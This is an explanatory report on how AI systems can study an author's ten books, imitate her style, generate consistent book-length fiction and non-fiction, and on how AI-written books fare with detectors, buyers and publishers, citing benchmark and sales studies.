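The GPT-5.5 figure is the least certain, because the researchers limited it to 100 questions per benchmark to save money. GPT-5.5 also scored only 13.1% as an agent, largely because it gave its answer in the required form in only a fifth of attempts. Correcting for that would bring it to 57.1%. The small model's gain of 31 percentage points is more interesting for someone with ten books, because it suggests that a system can learn to work through a text far longer than its context window by deciding what to write down. The small model did this at about a twenty-sixth of the cost of giving GLM-5.3 the full text.

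On the multi-step questions in *Narrative World Model* (2026), which presents a memory system for fiction writers, the remaining errors came from failing to find the right pages rather than failing to understand them. Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 176 questions correctly when it received the chapters that contained the evidence, but missed 18 when the memory system chose what it would read.

That is encouraging for an author who wants to check a detail, but less so for one who wants to trace a theme through all ten books. These tests also cover only one book or one continuous story at a time, and most of their questions have short answers that a grader can check. They don't cover the purpose of a scene or how the seventh book responds to the third. None of the tests included the leading models of December 2026, which may well do better.

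### Imitating the style

The best evidence on style comes from an experiment in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). The researchers had people and models write passages of up to 450 words in the style of each of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Annie Ernaux, Salman Rushdie, Margaret Atwood, Junot Díaz and Marilynne Robinson.

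The 28 human writers came from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes, which award the country's highest degree in creative writing. They earned $75 per passage and had no time limit. For each passage, they received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen in it, which the organisers had taken from a real passage by that author.

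In the first condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions as the writers. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors. They bought each author's complete works, cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe the content of each excerpt, and trained the model to turn the description back into the author's prose. The training data excluded the passages that the human writers were imitating.

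Judges then saw one human and one machine passage side by side, without labels, and chose the better one. To judge style, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the imitation closer to it. The judges were the 28 MFA writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated readers from Britain and the United States. Together they made 10,920 choices.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, meaning the odds that readers chose the machine's passage divided by the odds that they chose the human's. Odds ratios can make a preference look stronger than it is, so the table gives the machine's share of the choices in each comparison, with the odds ratio in brackets. With only two options, an odds ratio R corresponds to a share of √R / (1 + √R). The experts' odds ratio of 8.16, for example, means that they chose the machine's passage about three-quarters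 of the time.

| Machine text | Readers | Closer to the author's style | Better written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | MFA writers | 29% (0.16) | 27% (0.13) |
| Prompted | General readers | 51% (1.06) | 57% (1.82) |
| Fine-tuned | MFA writers | 74% (8.16) | 58% (1.87) |
| Fine-tuned | General readers | 80% (16.65) | 70% (5.42) |

Fine-tuning completely reversed the experts' preference on style. On quality, they modestly preferred the machine's writing, with a confidence interval of about 52% to 63% of choices. General readers liked the machine's writing even without fine-tuning, though they hardly agreed with one another about which passages were better.

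Fine-tuning also made the AI passages harder to detect. Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged 97% of the prompted passages, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. A second detector, GPTZero, flagged 91% of the prompted passages and none of the fine-tuned ones. This is partly because fine-tuning removed some features typical of AI prose, such as a high density of clichés, which had counted against the prompted passages among expert readers.

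The results did not depend on how much an author had written. Readers chose the machine's text more often than not for 29 of the 30 authors when judging style, and for 28 when judging quality. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost $25 to $276, with a median of $81. The MFA writers would charge about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. At the study's price of $25 per million tokens, training on the ten books would cost the author about $33.

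She would get less for the money than the comparison with $25,000 suggests. A passage of 450 words is less than half a percent of a novel. Readers who like it cannot tell from it whether chapter twenty is consistent with chapter two, whether the plot holds together, or whether they would still enjoy the voice after 300 pages. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that the models could not yet manage long narratives on their own, and that their cost figure leaves out the human work of steering and editing. They argue that a short passage still isolates the voice and quality that a longer work has to sustain, and that people also write novels piece by piece. This is reasonable for prose, but a novelist writing the next piece also has to decide what happens in it, which the original author had already done in the experiment.

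The human passages were also imitations, and MFA writers may do better in their own voices than in Atwood's. Nobody in the study judged a machine's passage to be better than Atwood's own. Each fine-tuned model contributed only one passage, which the researchers paired with three human ones. The overall result, based on 30 machine passages, seems reliable, but the win rate for any single author could reflect one unusually good or bad passage. The readers did not know which passages came from a machine, and they might have chosen differently if they had.

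The experiment shows that fine-tuning on an author's books can teach a model her style, but it gives no reason to think that the model also learns her plots. The training excerpts were short and separate, which suits learning sentences and tone but gives the model little chance to connect a death in book two with a silence in book nine. The researchers also did not test what the models knew about the books. An author who wants both style and plot should probably fine-tune for the style and keep the facts in files.

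In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu and Mireshghallah (2026) found that fine-tuning commercial models on Haruki Murakami's novels alone led the models to reproduce long passages from books by more than 30 other authors. Chakrabarty and colleagues found little overlap in wording between their generated passages and the authors' originals, but those passages were short. An author who generates a whole book this way would have to check it against other writers' books as well as her own.

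### Holding the author's views

A model could imitate an author's style perfectly and still defend an opinion on prisons that she gave up years ago. Testing for this requires someone who knows what the author thinks, and the best-known attempt used an author who could answer for himself, the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on 15 books and 269 articles by Dennett, who wrote about consciousness, belief and free will. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, and collected four answers to each from the model without selecting the best.

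Participants saw all five answers and tried to identify Dennett's, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Twenty-five experts on his work picked correctly 51% of the time, while the researchers had predicted 80%. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the machine's answers more often than Dennett's own. Readers of philosophy blogs picked correctly 48% of the time. Ordinary participants, who were asked to identify a human philosopher's answer, did only slightly better than chance.

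These results were striking for a model as weak as GPT-3, but they measure whether an answer is convincing, and some of the convincing answers misstated Dennett's views. Someone who has never read Dennett cannot notice these errors. The results therefore suggest that non-specialists are poor judges of whether a model has stated a philosopher's views accurately. This is a safer conclusion than the one in *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of language models in research, which cites the study as a sign that models can convincingly replicate philosophical reasoning, especially for non-specialists.

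The experiment also ignored when Dennett held a given view, as none of the ten questions asked what he thought at a particular date. Schwitzgebel and colleagues point to a tension between his early and later remarks on belief, and the model's training texts included both. If the model had answered with the early view, an expert might have picked that answer as authentic, and in one sense would have been right.

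There seems to be no published repeat of the experiment with a recent model. The nearest later work is on "digital twins", models built to reply as a particular person would. *TwinVoice* (2025), a benchmark for digital twins, uses an LLM judge to check whether the model's reply takes the same position as the person's real one, relies on the same reasoning and facts, and sounds the same. Scoring Dennett's imitator this way would have exposed an answer that had his tone but the wrong position. But the judge uses one real reply as the only standard, so the method cannot show whether a model could report that the person used to think otherwise.

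A test based on the ten books could use the order in which their author wrote them. Researchers could give a system the first nine, ask what she argues in the tenth, and have her mark the answers for position and reasoning, ignoring the prose. They could also ask what she would have said about prisons when she was writing book five. The second kind of question would be fairer, because if she changed her mind while writing the tenth book, even a friend who had read the other nine closely might have predicted the wrong answer.

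## Writing a coherent text of book length

Suppose the author now wants a draft of her eleventh book. A language model could give her 100,000 words by writing forty unrelated stories of 2,500 words each, but the forty chapters of a novel have to fit together. If the heroine, Marta, is an only child in chapter 3, she cannot call her sister in chapter 30. If a stranger threatens her in chapter 5, readers will expect to hear of him again.

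Keeping a book consistent gets harder with length because each new chapter has to agree with every earlier one. Ten chapters make 45 pairs that could conflict, and forty chapters make 780, about seventeen times as many. Many pairs have little to do with each other, so the difficulty probably grows more slowly than the number of pairs. It still grows faster than the text, according to Wan and Chen (2026) in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*. They consider consistency the main obstacle to longer machine-written stories.

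### Reaching the requested length

The simplest method is one-pass generation, where the model writes the whole text in a single response. Older models usually stopped far too early. In *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026), He, Yang and colleagues asked several models to write the same story five times each, with 100 sections and about 20,000 words. GPT-4o mini averaged 959 words and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 176. LongWriter-8B, a small model trained for long outputs, averaged 6,320 words, but its length varied widely, with a standard deviation of 45% of the average. Some responses stopped after a few sections with a remark about hoping to be helpful. Others skipped from an early section to the last one.

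Software can largely prevent a model from ending a text too early. In a study by He and colleagues, software adjusted the probabilities from which a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, picked its tokens. The model could no longer end the text before the final section, and once a section was long enough, the software made the next heading more likely. The average output rose from 445 words to 15,651, but the added pages may still lack a plot.

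Newer models are better at writing to a requested length, but are still unreliable. Wan and Chen requested stories in one response of 10,000 words, a tenth the length of a 100,000-word novel. DeepSeek-V4-Flash came within 20% of the requested length on 21% of first attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did so on 74%. Neither study tested the leading models of December 2026, which can produce far longer responses.

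### Carrying the story from chapter to chapter

In most systems, the model first writes an outline, then writes each chapter in a separate response with the outline in its context window. This makes the length manageable and gives the book a beginning and an end. But the model writes the outline before the chapters, so the outline cannot include details that the model adds along the way. If a character gets a scar in chapter 3, the outline will not mention it when the model writes chapter 20.

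A rolling summary fills some of this gap. After each chapter, the model rewrites a summary of the story so far, and it writes the next chapter from the outline and the summary. This takes only about one extra call to the model per chapter, but facts can change each time the model rewrites the summary. In one story that Wan and Chen examined, a magic stone sings in two early chapters when its owner meets a fellow hero. In the summary, the model gradually changed the singing to humming and pulsing, and wrote that the stone had never sung for its owner. A later chapter described the stone's song as its first in a long time. The summary was 2,644 words long by then, so the error came from paraphrasing rather than a lack of space. In another story, birth dates determine which characters are in danger. One character's birth date is given as 1961 in an early chapter, "approximately 1963" in the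 summary, and 6 February 1963 near the end.

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between named things, such as "Marta, sister of, Ilse". Before each chapter, software looks up links involving the people and places that will appear in it. The facts stay exact, but maintaining them takes many calls to the model. DOME, a system of this kind, made about 3,500 calls for one 10,000-word story, while a rolling summary needed 40. DOME also retrieves facts by matching names, so it can miss a fact the chapter depends on if that fact is about someone who isn't in the chapter.

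In explicit state tracking, the writing model keeps a structured record and edits individual entries as the story changes. Wan and Chen's NSTAgent works this way and requires no extra training, only a harness around an existing model.

### How NSTAgent keeps track of a plot

NSTAgent first has the model write a premise of about 300 words. For longer books, it adds a synopsis and a division into acts. The model then writes an outline that gives every chapter a title, a description and a target length. A book of 100,000 words has about 40 chapters. The outline does not change once it is written.

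For each chapter, the model receives the user's request, the whole outline and the current record, which Wan and Chen call the narrative state. It does not automatically receive any earlier prose, but it can reread up to three chapters and run up to five searches of the text. The model then writes the chapter, and the software rejects any draft that misses the target length by more than 20%. The model can also correct up to three factual slips in this chapter or earlier ones. Finally, it submits a single update to the narrative state, which has three parts:

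- **Character states** describe where each character is, what they want, know and own, how they relate to others and what condition they are in. A new description of a character replaces the old one.
- **Past events** are things that have happened, are not in the outline and may matter later. The model adds to this list but does not remove anything.
- **Future requirements** are promises to the reader, such as an unexplained clue or a confrontation that the story has led readers to expect. The model adds new ones and deletes those that a chapter has fulfilled.

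If P is the set of past events and F the set of future requirements, the update after chapter t is:

P(t) = P(t−1) ∪ {new events}

F(t) = (F(t−1) ∪ {new promises}) \ {fulfilled promises}

Suppose that in chapter 4 the model has Marta find a brass key in her dead father's coat, though the outline doesn't mention a key. Her character state then records that she has the key and has told nobody. The discovery goes into the past events, and the future requirements now include telling readers what the key opens. All of this is in the model's input when it writes chapter 5 and every later chapter.

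In chapter 12, Marta gives the key to her sister Ilse. The model replaces both character states, so that Ilse has the key and Marta does not, adds the gift to the past events, and leaves the promise open. In chapter 30, Ilse is ready to use the key. The model searches the earlier text, finds that the key had the number 17 stamped on it, and has her open locker 17 at the railway station. It then deletes the promise. The gift and the opening of the locker remain on the list of past events, so it would contradict the record if Marta found the key in her pocket in chapter 35.

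The method's weak point is that the same model writes the story and the record, and nothing checks one against the other. If the model mistakenly described the key as silver in chapter 12, it would record that too and repeat the error in later chapters. Wan and Chen found an example in a 10,000-word horror story. Bishop Armitage became Bishop Haldane partway through, and the new name entered the record and stayed there. An LLM judge reported 15 contradictions in that story and 6 in the version written with a rolling summary. The tool for correcting earlier text would have helped, but the models used it between 0.1 and 2.3 times per story on average.

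The record stays fairly small. At the end of one 110,700-word novel, it was about 18,500 words long and covered 17 characters, 153 past events and 6 unfulfilled promises. At that rate, the record for the author's ten earlier books would be roughly 170,000 words, which would fit in a window of a million tokens. However, Wan and Chen did not test a series. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 100,000-word novel cost $1.32 to generate, about the same as with a rolling summary.

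### Counting contradictions

To compare systems, researchers need a measure of how often a text contradicts itself. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, proposed consistency error density, which is the number of errors per 10,000 words:

density = errors / (words / 10,000)

A story of 25,000 words with five contradictions has a density of 2 per 10,000 words. Dividing by length matters because a model that writes less has fewer chances to make mistakes. GPT-4o and GPT-5 both averaged 0.09 errors per story, but GPT-4o's stories averaged 1,241 words and GPT-5's averaged 9,050, so GPT-4o's error density was about six times as high.

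ConStory-Bench consists of 2,000 requests for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. An LLM judge looks for contradictions and has to quote both of the conflicting passages. It sorts the contradictions into 19 types in five categories: timeline and plot, characters, the rules of the invented world, factual details, and narrative style. Contradictions were most common in factual details and timelines. In typical errors, a character's name changes, or a box of books is labelled as a 1983 donation although a character remembers her grandmother giving it away in the 1970s.

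When two passages in a story contradicted each other, the later one tended to appear around the middle. Li and colleagues give its average position for seven types of error, and six of these averages lay between 34% and 49% of the way through the story. If the two passages fell at random, the later one would on average come later, two-thirds of the way through. Models may make more mistakes in the middle, where a story has many open threads, but the judge may also miss more of the mistakes near the end.

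In two small Qwen models, entropy was also 12% and 19% higher in the passages with errors than in the text as a whole. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens, so the models were less certain than usual when they made errors. A harness could use a rise in entropy as a signal to stop and check the earlier text.

Li and colleagues tested their judge on 200 stories in which they had planted 1,000 errors. It found 55% of them, and 88% of its reports were correct. Two professional web novelists found fewer than a fifth of the errors. They are a weak benchmark for human readers, though, because they earned a dollar per story and finished all 200 within two days. A copy-editor with a week for one manuscript would presumably do much better.

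Error densities from different studies aren't comparable, even when the formula is the same. Li and colleagues report 0.113 for GPT-5, or about one error in 88,000 words. Wan and Chen report 5.4 for the newer GPT-5.6 Luna writing in one pass, nearly 50 times as high. Wan and Chen used a different judge with different instructions, which is a more likely explanation for the gap than such a large decline in OpenAI's models. In one of their own checks, changing only the instructions nearly tripled the number of reported errors. The figures are useful for comparing systems within one study, but they do not show how many mistakes an editor would find.

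### Why judges miss errors in long books

Dividing the error count by length gives a fair comparison only if the judge finds the same share of errors in long texts as in short ones, and it does not. Wan and Chen had a judge read complete stories by an early version of their system. It reported an average of 3.7 contradictions in stories of 20,000 words and 9.3 in stories of 100,000, so the number per word fell by half. The judge probably could not list everything that was wrong with a whole novel in one response, so the lower density is not good evidence that the system wrote more consistently as the book got longer.

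To solve this, they have the judge read the whole book but report only errors that show up near the end. They insert a marker before the last few chapters (the last four in a 40-chapter novel), leaving about 10,000 words after it whatever the book's length. The judge can use anything in the book as evidence, but it reports a contradiction only if the later of the two passages comes after the marker. It then has a similar amount of text to check each time, and a slip in chapter 39 still counts if it conflicts with chapter 1.

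The judge also has to detect conflicts between passages that are far apart. To test this, Wan and Chen planted 120 obvious contradictions, some between passages about 101,000 words apart. Their judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reported all 120 and put 119 in the right category. A weaker judge's score had dropped from 93% in the shorter stories to 53% in the longer ones, so the result depends on the judge. It is also weak evidence about subtle contradictions. In a quarter of the control passages, which contained no contradiction, DeepSeek-V4-Pro falsely reported the type of error it was looking for.

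The method provides almost no information about the first 90,000 words of a novel. If long books go wrong mostly in the middle, as the shorter stories in ConStory-Bench did, results from the last four chapters may be too favourable. However, these chapters are a demanding test of memory because they must be consistent with the most earlier text.

### Results from 10,000 to 100,000 words

Wan and Chen tested NSTAgent and a rolling summary on the same requests and outlines. They generated 100 stories for each combination at lengths up to 50,000 words, and 50 for each at 100,000 words. The table gives reported contradictions per 10,000 words.

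| Target length | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rolling summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, NSTAgent | GPT-5.6 Luna, rolling summary | GPT-5.6 Luna, NSTAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 words | 9.2 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 20,000 words | 10.9 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 50,000 words | 11.5 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| 100,000 words | 11.8 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 7.2 |

The rolling summary was slightly better in one comparison, GPT-5.6 Luna at 10,000 words, but chance could easily explain the difference. A capable model apparently needs only an ordinary summary to keep a short story consistent. From 20,000 words up, NSTAgent made fewer errors with both models, and its lead was largest at 100,000 words.

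The other methods would need to be redesigned to run at greater lengths, so they have results only at 10,000 words. With GPT-5.6 Luna, DOME, which has the most elaborate memory, had the worst result and cost the most. Its stories had a density of 11.4, compared with 8.0 for one-pass stories, although DOME's figure comes from just 20 stories.

NSTAgent's advantage is less certain than it appears in the table. The judge often counts one mistake as several types of error, and it listed each planted contradiction under about four types. Wan and Chen therefore also counted each type of error at most once per story. By that measure, NSTAgent was still ahead with GPT-5.6 Luna at 100,000 words, but its lead was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

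They also tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 20,000 words with parts of the system removed. Without the narrative state, the density rose from 8.4 to 9.4. Without the tools for rereading, searching and correcting earlier chapters, it rose to 9.8. Looking up the actual text was therefore at least as useful as having good notes, which fits the evidence that memory systems lose information when they write notes. However, GPT-5.6 Luna rarely searched and still benefited from NSTAgent on longer stories.

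A density of 7.2 would mean 72 reported contradictions in a novel of 100,000 words, if the last chapters are typical. Allowing for double counting, there might be about twenty separate mistakes. An author with a list could fix those in a few days. It is hard to say whether twenty is a lot, because neither study's main results include published novels for comparison. Human authors make such mistakes too. Conan Doyle gave Dr Watson a war wound in the shoulder in the first Sherlock Holmes novel and in the leg in the second.

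### Consistent books that readers find repetitive

The same experiments produced high scores for writing quality, but the scores were too similar to be of much use to an editor. The judge scored each story from 1 to 10 on five criteria, and the averages for NSTAgent and the rolling summary fell between 8.9 and 9.3 at every length, with both models.

Readers have been more critical. *AutoFiction* describes a platform that hosts 41 AI-written books in various genres and collects reviews, comments on chapters and paragraphs, and data such as reading time. According to early feedback, the books contain interesting descriptions and concepts but often fall short in long-range coherence and prose quality. Readers found repeated ideas, distracting details, and weak dialogue.

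These comments concern different books from a different harness, so they do not directly refute the scores. People who comment on AI-written novels may also be unusually critical or unusually patient. But most of the complaints are about things that a count of contradictions doesn't measure. A novel that ended every chapter with the same scene could still have a density of zero. None of the 19 error types in ConStory-Bench covers repetition or dull dialogue. Wan and Chen acknowledge that they had no human evaluation and that their measure misses repeated phrasing and flat style.

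The error count can also penalise good writing. Li and colleagues note that their method does not distinguish mistakes from deliberate contradictions, such as those that set up a surprise ending. If a narrator lies in chapter 2 and confesses in chapter 38, the method would count the contradiction as an error.

There is also independent evidence that LLM judges are unreliable on whole books. Yang and Jin (2025), in *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, collected 600 new novels with readers' ratings from Goodreads and compared several models' scores with those ratings. Commercial models such as GPT-4o gave the same book noticeably different scores on repeated runs, even with settings that should remove most randomness, though newer models may be more consistent. Scores matched readers' ratings better when they were averaged across chapters, or based on a summary with sample passages,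 than when the model revised a single verdict chapter by chapter. A small model trained on readers' reviews matched the ratings better than GPT-4o did.

Casual readers notice when a book is boring but miss many contradictions. The human comments therefore deserve more weight than the automatic counts in judging whether the books are worth reading, and less in judging whether their facts are consistent.

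Some developers train models specifically to write better prose. In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) argue that training a model to be a helpful and honest assistant makes it worse at fiction, which depends on deception, moral ambiguity and unreliable narrators. Their company, Pageshift Entertainment, took about 6,000 public-domain books and had other models summarise each one by scene, by chapter and as a whole. It then trained a model to do the reverse, expanding a short request into a detailed plan and the plan into the book's original text. This model beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in an evaluation of writing quality, but Zierstek and colleagues still list consistency over long texts as an unsolved problem. Their training and NSTAgent's record-keeping address different weaknesses, so a developer could reasonably try combining them.

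### Book-length non-fiction

A non-fiction book needs fewer invented facts than fiction, but its claims have to be true as well as consistent. *DeepWriter*, by Wang, Hu and colleagues, presents a system that writes non-fiction books of more than 100,000 words. The system drafts an outline and has several simulated experts debate it, with web searches to support their suggestions. It then finds sources for each section, writes the text, attaches citations, and finally adds pictures and boxes of trivia.

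DeepWriter scored 80.9 out of 100 on BookScore, an automatically graded measure that DeepWriter's developers designed, while the best earlier system scored 47.2. About 23 of DeepWriter's points came from trivia and pictures, which the earlier system did not produce. On the outline and main text alone, DeepWriter scored 58.4 and the earlier system scored 47.2.

The citations are a bigger concern for an author who would put her name on the book. The software links each passage to the source whose wording is closest in meaning, if the similarity is high enough. But a source can cover the same subject as a passage and contradict it, as with the author's two books on prison and deterrence. Wang and colleagues write in one place in their paper that 68% of citations passed an automatic check, and in another that 78% did. Either way, more than a fifth failed, so someone would have to check every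 reference in the book by hand.

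## Whether AI-written books find publishers and buyers

A book is publishable in a weak sense if a shop will list it for sale, in a stronger sense if strangers buy it, and in the strongest sense if a publisher that turns down most manuscripts accepts it. If a language model drafted most of the author's eleventh book, she could put it on sale within days and never sell a copy, or she could sell thousands of copies after every publisher had refused it.

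Anyone can upload an ebook to Kindle Direct Publishing, Amazon's self-publishing service, at almost no cost and without an editor's approval. Amazon limits daily uploads and requires authors to report AI-generated text, but it does not tell shoppers which books contain it. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) counted about 100,000 new English-language ebooks a month on Amazon until mid-2022 and more than 300,000 a month in late 2025. The share of new titles in which a detector found AI text rose from about zero in 2022 to 30% during 2023, 45% during 2024 and over 60% during 2025.

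### How detectors work and how often they err

Most evidence about AI-written books depends on AI-text detectors, because few authors disclose that they used AI. A typical detector is a neural network trained on texts known to be written by people or by language models. It learns which patterns of wording distinguish the two and uses them to estimate how likely a new text is to have come from a model, without any information about how the author worked.

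Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, distinguish a detector's false positive rate, the share of human-written texts it flags as AI, from its false negative rate, the share of AI texts it passes as human. They tested three leading commercial detectors and found Pangram close to perfect on medium and long texts. Most of the studies and disputes about AI-written books rely on Pangram. The company reports a false positive rate of 0.04% and a false negative rate of 0.14% for its May 2026 version, based on 566,745 texts.

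The chance that a flagged text is human depends on how many of the texts came from AI, as well as on the detector's false positive rate. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 manuscripts, 100 of them written by a model, and uses a detector with a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000. The detector would wrongly flag about one of the 9,900 human manuscripts and correctly flag nearly all of the other 100, so about one flag in a hundred would be false. People often mistake the false positive rate for the chance that a flagged text is human. *Scanning for Pangram errors*, a blog post by veryfineprint, the organiser of a romance readers' group, makes this mistake with an advertised rate of 1 in 10,000.

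Error rates measured on purely human and purely machine-written texts are also a poor guide to how detectors perform on mixed ones. If an author writes a chapter and has a model polish it, a detector may correctly flag the wording as AI-generated but mislead readers about who wrote the chapter. Detectors can miss AI text too. In the reader-preference experiment with fine-tuned models, an earlier version of Pangram flagged only 3% of those models' passages.

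Estimates of AI's share of all releases are more reliable than verdicts on single books, partly because they can be checked against the growth in releases. An author accused of using AI can't use this check to dispute a verdict. If AI accounted for all the growth since 2022, its share would be (300,000 − 100,000) / 300,000, or about 67%, by late 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel did this calculation for each month and got results close to the share found by detection.

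### What buyers paid for

*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed sales figures. The researchers took a random sample of self-published genre fiction, such as romance, fantasy and crime, released between January 2023 and March 2026, excluding titles with almost no sales. A major publisher supplied daily Amazon sales up to late June 2026. The final sample had 14,419 ebooks, and none came with a disclosure of whether it contained AI text.

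The researchers ran the full text of each book through Pangram, which divides a text into short windows and labels each one. A book's score is the percentage of windows with any label other than "Human Written":

P = 100 × (flagged windows / all windows)

They classed a book as having no AI text if P was 0, light AI text if P was above 0 and up to 25, and substantial AI text if P was above 25. The table covers sales before release and in the first 90 days after it.

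| AI text detected | Share of books | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Light | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Substantial | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

On average, a book with substantial AI text sold about 53% as many copies as a book with none. Books that were more than half AI text did slightly worse, making up 15.0% of titles but only 7.9% of sales.

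These figures pool more than three years of releases, so they obscure a steep rise over that period. Books with substantial AI text accounted for almost no sales in early 2023 but about 20% of sales in the second quarter of 2026. Books with light AI text accounted for another 19%.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also ranked the books in each genre every week. Books with light or substantial AI text held almost none of the top 25 places in early 2023 and about 40% by the second quarter of 2026. By the end of the period, 31% of the books entering the top 25 had substantial AI text. The rankings include only books in the sample, so the 40% figure may not apply to Amazon's own bestseller lists.

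The most successful book with substantial AI text sold 80,431 copies in its first year and brought in $643,000 before Amazon's commission. Each of the top fifteen brought in at least $220,000, and eight titles under one author name earned $1.7 million. Unless the detector was wrong about all of these books, readers will buy novels that contain a lot of AI text.

The successful AI books also shared more of their wording with existing books than other successful books or literary award novels did. Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for phrases of at least five words, such as "my stomach flip-flopping like a fish out of water", that appear in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a large snapshot of the web. Such phrases covered 41.6% of the text in the 200 top-earning books with substantial AI text, 37.2% in the 200 top-earning books with none, and 19.1% in 200 novels that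 had won or been finalists for literary awards. The measure does not show that anyone copied a particular book.

The scores are limited evidence of authorship. A score of 30 could mean that a novelist had a model write every third scene, or that the novelist wrote everything and had a model polish some of it. The light category is the least certain. If a novel has 300 windows and each has an independent 0.04% chance of a false flag, about 11% of wholly human novels would land in that category by chance. A human novel would need more than 75 false flags to reach the substantial category. Chance alone would almost never produce that many, but an author whose style resembles a model's might get many.

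Chakrabarty and colleagues also argue that AI books dilute the market, leaving less money for each book. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of sampled books that sold copies in a given quarter grew 19.2-fold, while revenue grew 8.9-fold. That comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because the sample includes only books released since January 2023. Titles would accumulate even at a constant rate of release, and most books sell best when they are new.

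Comparing each book's first 90 days is fairer. Between the 2023 and 2025 releases, revenue per selling book fell in six of eight genre groups. Among books with no AI text, it fell in seven of eight. The exception was fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, where it rose by 35% and where AI text arrived latest. This pattern fits dilution, but fantasy may have just become more popular. The comparisons are observational, as the researchers acknowledge, and cannot show that AI books caused the losses.

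### Ratings and reviews

Reimers and Waldfogel studied all kinds of books, using the number of ratings on Amazon as a stand-in for sales. They ran about the first 1,000 words of 48,193 titles through Pangram. AI books averaged 5.9 ratings and 4.22 stars, compared with 81.9 and 4.46 for human-written books. The human-written books included more old titles, which had had longer to collect ratings. After adjusting for age and category, Reimers and Waldfogel found that AI books got about 61% fewer ratings. Both studies find that AI books sell worse on average.

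The two studies differ on how common AI-written books are, mostly because they sampled different kinds of books. Reimers and Waldfogel included books that nobody buys, and categories such as travel and computing, where AI text is most common. Chakrabarty and colleagues studied only fiction and excluded books that nobody buys.

Much of the gap in the number of ratings comes from differences between the authors who use AI and those who don't. More than 40% of the books by authors who started publishing after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10% of those by returning authors. Among returning authors, the less successful were more likely to use AI. For someone who has already published ten books, the comparison between books by the same author is more relevant. In 2023, an author's AI books got about 35% fewer ratings than their other books, and the difference shrank over the next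 two years.

The two studies also give different impressions of the harm to other writers. Reimers and Waldfogel found that human-written books attracted about as many ratings as before, and that authors active before 2023 had increased their output. Chakrabarty and colleagues found falling revenue per book. Both could be right, since ratings across the whole shop could hold steady while revenue per book in genre fiction fell. Reimers and Waldfogel estimated in May 2026 that AI books had raised the benefit to readers, beyond what they paid, by about 7% in 2025. A later version of their paper, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, describes the gain only as modest.

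Few dissatisfied buyers say they suspect a book was written by AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) examined 863 reviews of one to three stars for 78 Amazon bestsellers, most of them about AI, computing, self-help, history or gardening. Reviewers suspected AI authorship in 4.4% of these reviews. The rate was 35.1% for books about generative AI, but that is only 13 of 37 reviews. Gardening books came next at 5.7%, and their reviewers pointed to signs such as authors who did not seem to exist. The book that drew the most suspicion still averaged 4.1 stars. These suspicions may be wrong, since Dibia cites experiments in which people identified AI text little better than chance. The low rate could mean that few of these bestsellers contain AI text, or that few readers notice it.

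### An author who says she uses AI

The case of Coral Hart, the pseudonym of a South African romance writer, does not depend on a detector to identify AI writing. She produced more than 200 novels with AI in 2025 and earned at least $100,000, according to *Human writers face an impossible race against chatbots*, The Decoder's summary of a New York Times report. She published the books under 21 pen names and sold roughly 50,000 copies, or about 250 per title. During an interview with the Times, her software wrote a novel in about 45 minutes.

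By October 2026, Hart had published 371 titles since she began using AI. In an interview with the news agency AFP, published in The Straits Times as *370 books in 20 months*, she said she had sold over a million books and earned more than $1 million so far that year. The sales figure is her own estimate and may include the several dozen books she wrote without AI.

Hart chooses the concept, style, characters and chapter outlines, using market research to suit particular readers. AI models then write a draft, suggest larger revisions and look for errors such as dropped plot threads or a character's eyes changing colour. Finally, a human proofreader rewrites some passages and removes remaining signs of AI. Hart had worked in publishing for 14 years before she started using AI this way, and says that just asking a chatbot for a book produces trash. Her sales are much stronger evidence of what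 an experienced author can do with AI than of what a model can do alone.

Hart's buyers often do not know she uses AI, because she mentions it only when a sales platform requires it. Elizabeth Ann West, whose company Future Fiction Press publishes only AI-generated novels and labels them as such, told the Times that these books sell fine if you hide the AI. Hart's sales therefore do not show how many people would knowingly buy an AI-written romance.

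### What selective publishers accepted

Three disputes in 2026 concerned novels that selective publishers had already accepted. In each case, the publishing history is clearer than the role of AI.

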